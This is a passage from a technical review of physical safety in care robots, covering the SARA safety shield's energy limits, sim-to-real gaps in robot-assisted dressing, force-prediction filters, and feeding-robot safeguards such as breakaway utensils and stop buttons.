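To measure how much the shield slows the arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six participants with motion capture. Each spent three minutes on each of five tasks: stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling robot modules. The arm stood still during these 30 recordings. The team then simulated the arm moving objects between two points on the same table, and compared its progress under several safety methods with its progress without a shield.

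| Safety method (blunt tool) | Progress compared with no shield | Proved safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop just before any contact becomes possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% | No |
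| SARA shield without clamping detection | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The user of a care robot is always within reach, so a fixed stop zone would keep the robot from working at all. Most of SARA shield's advantage over stopping before contact comes from permitting low-energy contact. Clamping detection adds another ten percentage points. This is odd for a blunt tool, whose limits are the same for clamped and free contact. The gain may come from body parts that might touch, since the stricter combined limit applies only when clamping is possible.

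People might behave differently around a moving arm, so the team repeated the tasks on a real Schunk LWA 4P arm, with the shield set for an edged tool. SARA shield achieved 93.7% of the unshielded baseline's progress, while stopping before contact achieved 55.9%. The baseline was again simulated, because running the arm without a shield beside a person would have been unsafe.

None of these comparisons involved a learned policy. The proof doesn't depend on one, but the progress figures could change, because a policy that keeps aiming at the person would trigger the failsafe much more often. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) that a filter acting only at the edge of safety may intervene abruptly when the planner above it repeatedly proposes unsafe motions. They recommend also building safety into the policy early.

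*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) has since used SARA's energy limits to analyse the motions of a learned system in a factory, though not as a running shield. It reports that the tool stayed between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, which made contact with a worker's head unlikely, so the team could concentrate on hands, arms and torso. A feeding robot works close to the head, so its safety analysis must include head contact.

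### How hard the robot hit

To test clamped contact, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a certified force-measuring device. They took five readings for each combination of four tool shapes and five body-part settings, and none of the 100 readings exceeded its limit. The team entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the tests did not check whether a sensor would have detected it. For the sharp tools, they calculated the force limits from the energy values with F = √(2KT). The readings are good evidence that the shield controls impact force, but they cannot show that a tool's edge would not injure skin.

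To test free contact, the team had the arm strike a pendulum whose mass they varied from 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms. They calculated the energy of each blow from how high the pendulum swung. Over 145 contacts, with energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules, the pendulum never received more energy than the limit.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. By conservation of energy, the pendulum's energy is a lower bound on the arm's energy, not an upper bound as Thumm and colleagues treat it, because the arm may have carried more than it passed on. Even in a perfectly elastic collision, the lightest pendulum would take only about two thirds of the energy of an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms. At higher speeds the readings fell well below the limits, and the team suspects that the collisions were not elastic. Some energy may then have gone into deforming the surfaces at the point of contact.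 The pendulum's swing doesn't measure that energy, which is the part that causes bruises in a collision with a person.

### The assumptions at the bedside

The proof requires the position of every body part, with a known bound on the error and the delay. Thumm and colleagues measured these positions with a motion-tracking system in a laboratory. In a bedroom, a blanket hides the legs, and the robot's own arm may block the view of the face. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) argues that even in factories, methods that adapt a robot's motion to the people nearby assume a fixed, well-placed sensor, and that researchers usually test these methods in simulation or with a single arm in a laboratory.

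Cameras can replace the tracking markers, but the guarantee then becomes statistical. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) combined SARA shield's no-contact check with a learned system that estimates a person's pose and predicts the next 0.4 seconds of movement. They used conformal prediction, which uses errors on data kept out of training to size each predicted region so that it contains the true position at a chosen rate, here 99.99%. They bounded the rate of dangerous failures at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just under the 10⁻⁶ ceiling for performance level d, the reliability grade that collaborative robots commonly need.

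The team describes this result as necessary but not sufficient for certification, which also requires safeguards such as protection against software faults. Their system has no redundant hardware. The figure also depends heavily on the test data, which came from one person in a public dataset. The simulation placed that person in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. When a robot washes or feeds someone, that person is in its path almost all the time, about 26 times as long. If failures rose in proportion, the rate would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, far above the ceiling.

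The speed limit of 1.6 metres a second comes from a standard on where to place guards around machines, and it describes how fast people approach equipment. The 2022 and 2026 studies cite the same standard for a limit of 2 metres a second, and the 2026 team removed any faster movement from its test data. A muscle spasm might exceed these speeds. Someone would have to measure this in the people the robot is meant to serve, because the proof no longer applies if a person moves faster than the limit even once.

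The shield accounts for a person's speed when it checks whether contact can happen, but not when it calculates how hard the contact would be. It assumes that people do not actively move into harmful contact. That is reasonable for an alert worker, but the woman with multiple sclerosis in Jenamani and colleagues' study has spasms that move her towards the utensil, and other users lean forward to take a bite. A 4.5-kilogram head moving at 0.3 metres a second carries 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, nearly twice the shield's limit for the face, even if the fork is still.

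The energy check does not cover sustained pressure. An arm that presses a spoon against the palate with 20 newtons without moving has no kinetic energy, so it satisfies any energy limit. Thumm and colleagues state that SARA shield limits the first impact and that another mechanism must handle what follows. In their tests, a force sensor on the tool triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds. A care robot would need such a mechanism most of the time it is working, and the cap on position error described earlier is one candidate.

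Clamping detection also needs a map of everything that could trap a body part, and it assumes that these objects do not move. In care settings they often do, because backrests tilt, wheelchairs roll and a carer may lean over the bed. If the map omits a headrest, the shield may treat a trapped head as free and apply the wrong limit. Soft control is also a problem, because the proof assumes that the arm stays close to its planned path. At the soft setting used earlier, a push of 10 newtons moves the arm 5 centimetres off its path. The shield would have to allow for that deviation, which would make it more cautious close to the person, where a care robot has to work.

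### When a stopped robot is still dangerous

Every failsafe trajectory ends with the arm at rest, and the proof treats that state as safe however long it lasts. This assumption usually holds in a factory because the worker can step away. It can fail when the robot has already put a tool or a garment in place, because the person is then attached to the robot or surrounded by it.

If someone's head moves 2 centimetres onto a fork between their teeth, an arm that holds its position pushes back with 4 newtons at the soft setting used earlier and 40 newtons at the stiff one. Withdrawing the fork quickly is also hazardous, because the tines may drag across closed teeth.

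Wu and colleagues' feeding robot switches to a compliant controller while it transfers food, and triggers an emergency stop when the force exceeds a set limit. The limit helps detect trouble, but if a bite or a spasm caused the force, stopping leaves the fork where it was, and the next head movement can raise the force again.

When a dressing robot stops, the sleeve stays as taut as it was, with the person's arm inside and the robot still holding the other end. If the person loses balance or their shoulder tightens, the sleeve pulls on the joint even though the robot has not moved. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) treats the stop as the start of a recovery. When the force passes 35 newtons, the robot pauses and asks the user what to do. It can then adjust its path, abandon the task, or become compliant so that the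 user can free the cloth.

Abandoning the task may also leave someone half dressed and unable to finish alone. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) models dressing as ten stages with a probability for each transition, and updates those probabilities during use. The software checks whether the chance of abandoning the task stays below 10% and the chance of finishing stays above 90%. This check treats stopping as an outcome to avoid, but it is a proof about the model of the task and does not limit the force at the shoulder.

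During surgery, breathing shifts the organs in the abdomen, so a needle held rigidly in place can tear the tissue around it. Pulling the needle out may cause bleeding. The safe response depends on what the instrument is holding or cutting at that moment.

The induction argument could still work with a different final state. That state would have to remain safe however the person moved next, and the robot would need a verified way to reach it from every state it might enter. For feeding, one option is an arm that follows the head while keeping the force on the mouth below a limit. Another is a fork held still well away from the face, but the fork has to pass the teeth to get there, so a proof would need a model of the mouth, including when it might close.

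### Guarantees for intended contact

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 address contact that is part of the task. The closest to caregiving is *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot picks small objects out of a person's open palm. Its policy was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for gentle contact. In simulation, contact force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of runs with a policy rewarded only for reaching the object, and in 0.2% with the final policy. For the remaining cases, *ContactRL* adds a shield based on a control barrier function, which scales down any commanded speed that would take the kinetic energy above 0.30 joules.

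Twelve healthy participants then took part in 360 handovers with the real robot. Every contact stayed below 10 newtons, and 95% stayed below 7. In separate reaching trials, the robot came within a centimetre of the target only half the time, and some participants adjusted their hands to help it.

Mulkana and colleagues infer from the energy limit that the force can never exceed 50 newtons, but this does not follow. With the ISO stiffness for the hand, 75 newtons per millimetre, an impact of 0.30 joules on a clamped hand produces √(2 × 75,000 × 0.30) ≈ 212 newtons. For a free hand of 0.6 kilograms, the formula for two moving objects gives about 133 newtons. The algorithm also uses an end-effector mass of 0.93 kilograms, and if that figure excludes the moving arm, the real energy is higher. The proof covers the energy of the modelled mass, whereas the low forces were measured and probably result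 more from the slow approach the policy learned than from the shield.

Wong, Stölzle and colleagues (2025) limit force directly in *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*. Their controller keeps the predicted contact force below the permitted force along the whole body of a flexible arm. This is closer to what care requires, because it applies to steady pressing as well as to impact. But the prediction treats each contact as a spring and damper of known stiffness, and it requires the position and shape of every obstacle. If tissue is twice as stiff as the model assumes, the same indentation produces twice the predicted force. The team tested the method in two-dimensional simulations.

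Other researchers limit the total energy a robot can release. They use an energy tank, a variable in the controller that tracks how much energy the arm has left to do work on its surroundings. The controller restrains the arm when the tank runs low. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) applies this to a learned policy both in training and in use. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) does so for an arm that pushes a box and slides an object through a maze. Neither system touched people. These methods guarantee passivity, meaning that the robot cannot release more energy than it has been allotted or has taken in.

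Pagliarani and colleagues point out that passivity does not guarantee staying below an injury threshold. A tenth of a joule delivered over 5 centimetres of soft movement corresponds to an average force of 2 newtons, but over one millimetre it corresponds to 100 newtons. An energy tank can stop a faulty policy from pushing indefinitely, but the robot still needs a separate limit on force or pressure.

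Pagliarani and colleagues add that any guarantee about contact force depends on the models of contact and injury behind it, and that clamping and contact through a tool need their own criteria. They propose that a robot should predict a safety margin for each action, 1 − F/F_max, and a lower bound that the true margin falls below in no more than a chosen share of trials. The robot would act only if the lower bound were positive, and would otherwise switch to a defined fallback. With a share of 1% and 90 bites a day, the true margin could fall below its bound almost once a day, though this would not always mean that the force exceeded its limit. The proposal's advantage over a fixed contact model is that it represents uncertainty about the person's tissue and movements. Its designers would still have to specify a fallback that is safe while the fork is in the person's mouth.

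## Robot-assisted dressing and the gap between simulation and reality

A dressing robot touches people mainly through cloth. In the usual research task, the robot already holds a garment by its shoulder opening and must pull the sleeve over a seated person's hand, around the elbow and up to the shoulder. If the sleeve catches at the elbow, pulling harder only tightens it. No simple formula describes how a sleeve slips and catches, so the task suits a learned policy. Researchers do much of the training in simulation.

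For *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning in NVIDIA's FleX physics simulator and prepared 6,750 combinations of garment, body and arm pose. A million training steps would take more than 13,000 real trials of 75 steps each, and most of their volunteers had sore arms after 30. Early policies can also be dangerous. In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) describe simulated robots that stretched a garment against the person's neck or shoved the person because the reward favoured progress over safety.

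Wang and colleagues' policy receives a point cloud, the set of points a depth camera measures on the arm and garment, plus one point for the gripper. It outputs a small movement and rotation of the robot's hand. On a manikin in one pose, the sleeve covered a marker near the shoulder in all 50 trials. With 17 people aged 19 to 29, who held five different poses, the sleeve covered the marker in 57% of 425 trials.

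Researchers usually quote the share of arm length covered, which averaged 86%. This measure is lenient because it counts partial dressing. A weaker policy in the same study covered 63% of the arm but reached the marker in only 1% of trials, because it usually got stuck at the elbow.

### Where simulated dressing goes wrong

Part of the sim-to-real gap comes from contact physics. Slack cloth exerts almost no force, but once it is taut, a small extra movement adds a lot. If a taut sleeve has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a simulator that misplaces the cloth by one centimetre gets the force wrong by 10 newtons, even though the image looks almost right. A policy can therefore learn from simulation where to move, but not how hard it is pulling.

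Simulators reproduce the shape of cloth more accurately than its force, and slow motion more accurately than fast motion. *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (2023) found low shape errors in a slow task for all four simulators it tested, including FleX. In *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared simulated garments with real ones that robot arms lifted, folded and flung. In Isaac Sim, a newer NVIDIA simulator, garments often twisted or inflated when the gripper touched them, and in PyBullet, grippers passed through the cloth. The team's own simulator did better, but its average error for a T-shirt was three times as large in flinging as in folding. Nobody wore the garments in these tests, so the tests do not cover the force on a limb.

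FleX also becomes unstable when cloth interacts with a moving arm, so Wang and colleagues kept their simulated people still. Other simulators can model a moving arm, often by replacing it with simple cylinders. But these simulators are still not accurate enough for cloth around a moving limb, as Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*.

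A separate problem is that the sleeve hides more of the arm from the camera as dressing progresses. Wang and colleagues recorded the arm before dressing began and gave the policy that recording throughout, which works only while the arm stays still. If the elbow bends slightly under the cloth, the sleeve may snag without any visible change. Real point clouds also have holes and mislabelled points that simulated ones lack.

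Human behaviour is the hardest part to simulate. Clegg and colleagues modelled the person's behaviour with a second neural network, trained together with the robot's network to finish the task. Some of their simulated people had involuntary arm movements, a weak arm or an elbow with limited range. Policies trained only with a fully capable person succeeded every time when the person had involuntary movements, but only 57% of the time when elbow range was limited and 53% when the arm was weak. Training with people who had limited elbow range raised the success rate to at least 95% across the range of elbow limits.

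The result for involuntary movement is less reassuring than it seems because the model represents this movement by adding random noise, of up to 15% of each joint's range, to the arm's target position. Random noise largely cancels out over time, whereas a spasm can push the arm in one direction for seconds. The simulated people were also cooperative, and someone who is confused or in pain may not be.

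### Predicting force before the robot moves

If simulated forces are unreliable, one option is to learn about force from real people and keep simulation for everything else. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, kept the simulation-trained policy and added a second network that predicts the force one step ahead. At each step the robot samples a set of possible actions and solves

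maximise π(a | o) subject to d(o, F, a) ≤ τ

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the dressing policy assigns to action a, given the point cloud o. The force model d predicts the force from the point cloud, the last five force readings F and the proposed action. The robot discards every action whose predicted force exceeds the threshold τ, then carries out the remaining action that the dressing policy rates highest. The team set τ at 5.4 newtons, based on the forces in successful trials and their own view of what would be comfortable.

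The team trained the force model on 264 real trials with 11 people aged 22 to 50. Some of the robot's actions were random, to widen the range of forces in the data. The team then tested the system in 240 trials with 10 new people aged 19 to 36, and 80 of these trials used the filter. A trial stopped if the measured force passed 15 newtons or the participant asked to stop.

The filter made dressing gentler and raised the share of the arm covered from 71% to 81%. Simulated garments are often stretchier and more slippery than real ones, so the original policy had little training on sleeves catching on someone. Rising force is an early sign of a catch, and avoiding that rise kept the sleeve moving. Participants' median rating was 6 out of 7 for successful dressing, appropriate force and comfort.

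To measure excess force, the team averaged the amount above 5.4 newtons over all time steps, counting steps below the threshold as zero. The average was between 0.34 and 0.39 newtons with the two comparison policies and 0.089 newtons with the filter. This is a large improvement, but a low average can include brief high forces. In a 75-step trial, a single step at 12 newtons would give about the same average as the filter's if every other step stayed below the threshold.

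The prediction error is also an average, which can hide rare large errors. It was 0.006 newtons on the people who supplied the training data and 0.048 on new people, nearly eight times as much. Sun and colleagues consider this small, and it is for typical steps, but a model that was wrong by 4 newtons on one step in a hundred and exact on the rest would have an average error of only 0.04 newtons. A safety argument requires the errors on high-force steps. It also requires evidence of how well the wrist sensor reflects the force on the skin, because the model learned to predict the sensor's reading.

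In 4% of time steps, none of the sampled actions had a predicted force below the threshold, so the robot carried out the one with the lowest prediction. Unlike the SARA shield, the filter has no verified fallback, so it makes high forces rarer but doesn't rule them out. The 15-newton stop is the stronger safeguard because it uses measured rather than predicted force, but it can act only after the force has risen.

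### Dressing an arm that moves

All of these volunteers held their arms still. Hao and colleagues, from the same laboratory, let participants move their arms and gave the policy only the part of the arm that the camera could currently detect. They ran the simulation-trained policy in 192 trials with eight people aged 21 to 29, who made eight different arm movements in three garments. They then fine-tuned the policy on recordings of these trials, without further trial and error on people.

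Force is an input to the new policy instead of a test applied afterwards. At several layers of the network, the force reading produces a set of multipliers Γ and offsets B, which change the visual features V:

V′ = Γ ⊙ V + B

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature has its own multiplier. The same picture can therefore lead to different movements depending on whether the sleeve is pulling. To label the recordings with rewards, the team combined a vision-language model's judgement of which of two images showed better progress with the assumption that later images usually do. They also subtracted a penalty for force:

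penalty = 0.1 × min(1, f/8)²

where f is the force in newtons. Eight newtons was the 95th percentile of the recorded forces. The penalty stops growing there, so a pull of 17 newtons cost the policy no more than a pull of 8. This may matter little for comfort, since 95% of readings were lower, but the remaining 5% are the ones most likely to hurt someone.

The test involved 12 new people aged 21 to 39 and 264 trials, 168 of them with the new policy. The garments were also new, with long, narrow sleeves that did not stretch. On average, the policy covered 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. Hao and colleagues stopped any trial in which the force exceeded 18 newtons. Participants' ratings of the force showed that dressing felt acceptable, but the paper does not report the forces themselves, so readers cannot tell how close they came to the limit.

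In the 48 comparisons where all three policies were tested on the same garments and movements, the new policy covered more of the arm than either the 2023 force filter or the vision-only policy. Its median ratings were 6 out of 7 for success, appropriate force, comfort and robustness to movement, compared with 4 or 5 for the others. All the differences were statistically significant except the one in robustness between the new policy and the vision-only policy.

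In a separate PyBullet comparison with simulated moving arms, the new policy covered 64% of the upper arm, the older force filter 37% and the vision-only policy 36%. The team had trained the filter's force model in PyBullet, so unfamiliar cloth physics cannot explain its poor result. They argue that the filter struggled because the force at the next step depends on where the arm moves, which the model cannot predict. The comparison did not measure force, so the filter may still have reduced the force on the arm.

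The new policy did worst when people lowered their arms. It covered 40% of the upper arm, compared with 73% to 87% for the other movements. In one failure, the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. The garment hid almost the whole arm, and some participants pulled hard enough to drag the sleeve and the gripper down. The training garments had wide or stretchy sleeves, so the data probably contained few pulls like these. In another failure, a participant scratched their head and the robot turned inward before the sleeve had reached the elbow. It then moved across the front of the body without making progress.

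The first failure is more worrying for care, since people with weak muscles may lower an arm because they cannot hold it up, rather than on request as a healthy volunteer does.

### Newer dressing systems

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the force filter, trained the real-world policy in *Dressing in Motion* without simulated data. The policy learned by imitation from 210 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot and the participant held still. To cope with movement, the software tracks the patch of bare arm nearest the sleeve's edge and shifts the robot's next position by the distance the patch has moved, up to a cap.

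Nine people took part in 252 trials. In the 36 trials that used the full method, it covered 88% of the arm on average. It covered the whole arm during four regular movements, such as waving, but only 77% while participants used a phone and 50% while they reached for an object. The version without motion tracking covered slightly more in the reaching trials, at 60%, although each figure comes from about six trials.

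The policy has no force input, and the limit on tool force was 120 newtons. That is above the forearm pain thresholds that Behrens and colleagues (100 newtons) and Han and colleagues (45 newtons) found with small blunt surfaces. A sleeve spreads the load more widely, and the forces during dressing were probably far lower, but this can't be checked because the study reports comfort ratings rather than measured forces.

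| Study | People tested | Arm | Trials with the final policy | Arm length covered | Force that stops a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 17, aged 19–29 | Still | 425 | 86% | None |
| Sun and colleagues (2023) | 10, aged 19–36 | Still | 80 | 81% | 15 N |
| Hao and colleagues | 12, aged 21–39 | Moving | 168 | 85% | 18 N |
| Sun and colleagues (2026) | 9, ages not given | Moving | 36 | 88% | 120 N |

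The studies used different garments, poses and movements, so their coverage figures can't be used to rank the methods. Sun and colleagues (2023), for example, chose the hardest garments and poses from the earlier study.

Liu, Han and Wang (2026), in *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation*, run the simulator while the robot works. Two arms hold a coat, cameras track the coat and the person, and a fast cloth model predicts how the fabric will respond to each possible movement. The model also estimates where the hidden cloth is, which reduces the perception problem. The robot can correct its plan ten times a second. The team tested it on a dummy and then on people who sat, stood or moved to help. But the simulator computed the published forces, so they cannot be used to check whether its contact physics is right.

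The method also uses the first sleeve to pull the wearer's arm towards the second. This is reasonable if the arm follows easily, but it could injure someone whose shoulder is stiff or partly dislocated after a stroke. The controller models the wearer as passive, with an arm that will follow the sleeve.

### When the force model meets a different body

The force model is a second learned component with its own limits, and it was trained on data from people whose arms behaved predictably. Sun and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their volunteers were younger than most people who need help dressing. They expect a model trained on older people to work well for older people, because their own model worked for new volunteers close in age to those it was trained on. This is plausible for differences in arm size and shape, which the camera can measure, but less convincing for differences in muscles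 and joints.

Contracture is a lasting shortening of muscle or other tissue that stops a joint from moving through its full range. An arm with a contracted elbow can have the same shape and position as a healthy arm, so before the sleeve pulls, the force model receives the same input for both and predicts the same force. But the contracted arm resists the pull instead of giving way as a healthy arm would. Recent force readings can reveal this difference only after the robot has started to pull.

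Spasticity makes muscles resist more the faster they are stretched. An action that is gentle on a relaxed arm may therefore meet strong resistance, and slowing down may help more than changing direction. Tremor poses a timing problem, because Parkinson's tremor typically runs at four to six cycles a second, while Hao and colleagues' robot takes about one second per step. The researchers designed the arm movements to represent tremor and spasticity, but volunteers in the data-collection study were told to move more slowly than they naturally would.

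The threshold has the same problem as the prediction, because Sun and colleagues (2023) chose 5.4 newtons partly from trials that went well with healthy volunteers. A force that is comfortable for them may be too high for someone with a painful shoulder, even if the model predicts it perfectly. Retraining the model would not fix this, because someone has to find out what each user can tolerate.

The prediction is still useful because the robot measures the force after every step and can compare it with the predicted force. A run of large errors would suggest that the person differs from the training group, and the robot could then slow down or call a carer. None of the dressing studies tested such a runtime monitor. Until someone does, the learned filter is best treated as a way to make dressing smoother, with separate limits on force and position error to protect the user.

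### Weighing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to vary the simulation, a technique called domain randomisation. Wang and colleagues randomly removed points from the simulated garment, thickened and thinned its outline, and added noise to the gripper's position. Training directly on such data often fails, so they first trained policies on clean data, then trained the final policy to imitate them while it received the noisy version. This addresses errors in perception but does not correct errors in the simulated forces. Clegg and colleagues' work shows that varying the simulated person also helps, provided that the simulation includes the person's impairment.

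A stronger force penalty in training may help least for people with weak arms, for whom limiting force matters most. When Clegg and colleagues added one late in training, the share of simulated runs that stayed below 50 newtons rose from 9% to 95% for a fully capable person, but only from 33% to 65% for a person with a weak arm.

Fine-tuning on real trials has the best evidence, since Hao and colleagues' fine-tuned policy outperformed the original on real, moving arms. But people have to provide the data, and the first trials use a policy that is not yet good enough. The force filter's training also included random actions. Healthy volunteers can accept that risk for an hour, but it is much harder to justify for people with contractures, whose data would be most valuable.

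Calibrating simulators against measured contact could reduce that burden. Clegg and colleagues adjusted the stiffness, damping and friction of simulated cloth until its forces matched those from one real dressing run, in which a robot pulled a hospital gown onto another robot's arm. A policy trained in the adjusted simulator then dressed the robot arm, held straight, in 18 of 20 real trials, with forces averaging 1.0 newton and peaking at 8.4. With the elbow bent at 45 degrees, a second policy succeeded in all 20 trials, and forces peaked at 3.3 newtons.

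These real measurements are more informative than simulated forces, but they cover one gown and a rigid arm. Sun and colleagues (2023) note that earlier calibrated simulators still made large errors when a garment deformed in ways absent from the calibration data. Hu and colleagues measured the stiffness, thickness and weight of their fabrics with laboratory instruments, but they tuned friction on one representative garment and applied the result to all the others. Friction against skin or a nightshirt may be quite different, and it helps determine whether a sleeve slides or catches.

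It would be sensible to calibrate the simulated cloth first, then pull sleeves onto an instrumented dummy arm whose joints can be made stiff, weak or shaky. The dummy could provide the high-force examples that no one should collect from patients. A bathing project described later calibrates a simulated body against a manikin in a similar way. Trials with people who have these conditions would still be needed afterwards, with low force limits and a therapist present, because a dummy cannot report pain.

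## Robot-assisted feeding and the detection of failures during a bite

A feeding robot brings a hard, narrow tool close to the eyes and then between the teeth dozens of times in a meal, whereas in dressing, a sleeve spreads its load along the arm. For each bite, the robot picks up food, approaches the face, enters the mouth or stops just before it, waits while the person takes the food, and withdraws. The hazards and the value of a force limit change from step to step.

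| Step | Main hazards | Does a force limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up food | Piece too large, too hot or of the wrong texture | No |
| Approach | Utensil heads for an eye or for someone else's face | Only after contact, which is too late for an eye |
| Enter the mouth or stop before it | Utensil hits teeth, gums or palate; jaw closes on it | Yes |
| Release | Food stays on the fork or drops too far back | No |
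| Withdraw | Tines drag across lips or teeth; a cup leaves too early | Partly |
| After the bite | Choking, aspiration, next bite arrives too soon | No |

The Georgia Tech robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* sometimes took too much food, which then usually spilled on the way to the mouth. Interviews with 21 people who need help with meals guided the design of an arm for feeding, drinking and mouth wiping in *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025). One of those people has a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for breathing, and has to eat slowly, so a bite that comes too soon is hazardous even if the robot delivers it gently.

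During the approach, the robot mainly has to locate the user's mouth correctly. FEAST accepts a detected head only if it is inside a zone that the researchers fit to the user's range of motion before the meal. Without this check, the system might mistake a carer standing behind the user for the user. The Georgia Tech robot stores the position of the mouth after the first successful bite and reuses it to save time. The user can press a button to update the position, but someone who has slowly slumped in a chair may not think to do so.

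A force sensor can miss both choking, in which food blocks the airway, and aspiration, in which food or drink enters the airway instead of the gullet, because neither requires force. A robot could place a piece of apple on the tongue with a tenth of a newton and withdraw normally, and the person could still choke on it without the sensor registering anything wrong. A carer may not notice aspiration either, because some people aspirate without coughing.

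The Georgia Tech team managed this risk by limiting which foods each participant ate. The eight people with motor impairments in the main study had no difficulty eating the foods offered. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and trouble chewing and swallowing, used the robot at home, but he sat upright and ate only yogurt. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the trials provide almost no evidence about aspiration. The team suggests that future robots may need an alarm to call a carer. If the user could not press a button while choking, the robot would have to recognise the emergency itself.

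### Soft tips, breakaway holders and stop buttons

The simplest protection is a soft utensil. FEAST comes with a silicone fork, a silicone straw and a soft-tipped mouth wiper. Its safety rules allow only the silicone fork for bites offered outside the mouth. But one of the two people in the home trials, who prefers to lean forward for each bite, used a metal fork at every meal, so a safety argument has to cover the forks people actually choose.

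FEAST's fork also sits in a holder that breaks under excessive force, like the one Gordon and colleagues used. In *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025) measured the force at which such a part breaks. They 3D-printed a U-shaped shaft with a slot where it should snap, then dropped weighted samples onto a force sensor from increasing heights.

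| Slot depth | Printed wall layers | Approximate breaking force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 6 | 75.6 N |
| 1 mm | 3 | 65.0 N |
| 2 mm | 6 | 53.1 N |
| 2 mm | 3 | 45.0 N |

They chose the second version because its measured breaking force matches the ISO force limit for the face. That measurement comes from a single reading. Of three samples dropped from the critical height, two broke and one withstood a peak force of 65.0 N, so the true breaking force is probably slightly higher.

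The designers cannot lower the release force very far, because the same shaft has to withstand the force of picking up food. Chang and colleagues measured the force needed to scoop uncooked black beans and multiplied it by 2.5 to get a minimum strength of 25 N. But 65 N is far too high for the inside of a mouth. If the rim of a spoon touched 0.2 cm² of tissue, that force would produce a pressure of 325 N/cm², about three times the ISO limit for the jaw muscle.

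Chang and colleagues designed the holder to break in sudden impacts, and a slow push may never break it. At the soft setting of 200 newtons per metre used earlier, the policy would have to set its target 32 centimetres beyond the point of contact to produce 65 N. The holder is therefore a last defence against a violent collision, and smaller forces need another limit, such as Nanavati and colleagues' stop at 1 N. When the holder breaks, the tip stays in the mouth, and a person who cannot use their hands needs someone else to remove it.

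FEAST also detects collisions by comparing the measured torque at the joints with the torque its model predicts. This check is off whenever the arm is under compliant control, including during every bite inside the mouth. During those bites, the arm's compliance, the breakable holder and the stop buttons provide most of the protection.

While the Georgia Tech robot is moving, its stop button fills the whole tablet screen, so the user does not have to aim. Pressing it returns the arm to the starting pose of the current step. One participant with numb fingers still had trouble with the touchscreen and preferred physical buttons, while another lacked the hand strength for anything but the touchscreen. FEAST gives users both a physical stop button and a web page. One of its users controls the pointer on the web page with a tracker that follows a reflective dot on the nose. This person cannot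 check the screen while a tool is at the mouth, and would have to move their head against the fork to use the pointer during a bite.

### What a simulated mouth can show

*Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) compared spoon paths in a simulator. San, Ravichandram and colleagues built a soft head from a photograph and attached it to a rigid skull with a movable jaw. A simulated arm inserted a spoon at angles of 80 to 110 degrees and depths of 50 to 100 millimetres. The jaw then closed, and the arm withdrew the spoon along one of several paths.

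Moving the spoon straight in and straight out worked best. At an entry angle of 90 degrees and a depth of 70 millimetres, slightly more than the length of the spoon's bowl, the peak force was 2.89 N. Entering at 110 degrees to a depth of 50 millimetres gave a lower peak force, 2.08 N, but a higher total force over the whole bite. The peak came as the jaw closed on the spoon on the best path, but during withdrawal on a poorly chosen one. Exit angles far from 90 degrees made the spoon rotate inside the mouth, which raised the force.

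The ranking of the paths is more useful than the force values. Each force is an average over all the points in contact at that moment, so the load on a single tooth could be higher. The total is the sum of these averages over every time step, so it would roughly double if the simulator's time steps were half as long.

The simulated head also stays still and has no moving tongue or lips and no detailed mouth cavity. San and colleagues have not yet compared its forces with real ones. Because the model leaves out gagging, it does not penalize placing the spoon too deep. The Georgia Tech robot places the utensil 4 centimetres inside the mouth by default and lets users adjust the depth a centimetre at a time, which is safer than adopting the simulated optimum of 7 centimetres.

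### Evidence from real meals

In the Georgia Tech study, the first author, who has no disability, ate with the robot on 22 days. Feeding failed in 16 of 444 runs (3.6%), and none of these failures was an injury. The causes were a camera fault, false alarms from the robot's monitor, tool collisions due to a system fault, a system freeze and some unknown problems.

Even if no one was injured in the 444 runs, that would rule out only injury rates above about 1 in 150, at 95% confidence. Someone who takes 90 bites a day takes 150 in less than two days.

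The eight people with motor impairments received their food in 99 of 100 attempts, and the one failure was an accidental press of the stop button. However, the robot achieved this with its automatic safety monitor set to be less sensitive than usual, which the team did to avoid false alarms because an experimenter was always ready to stop the arm.

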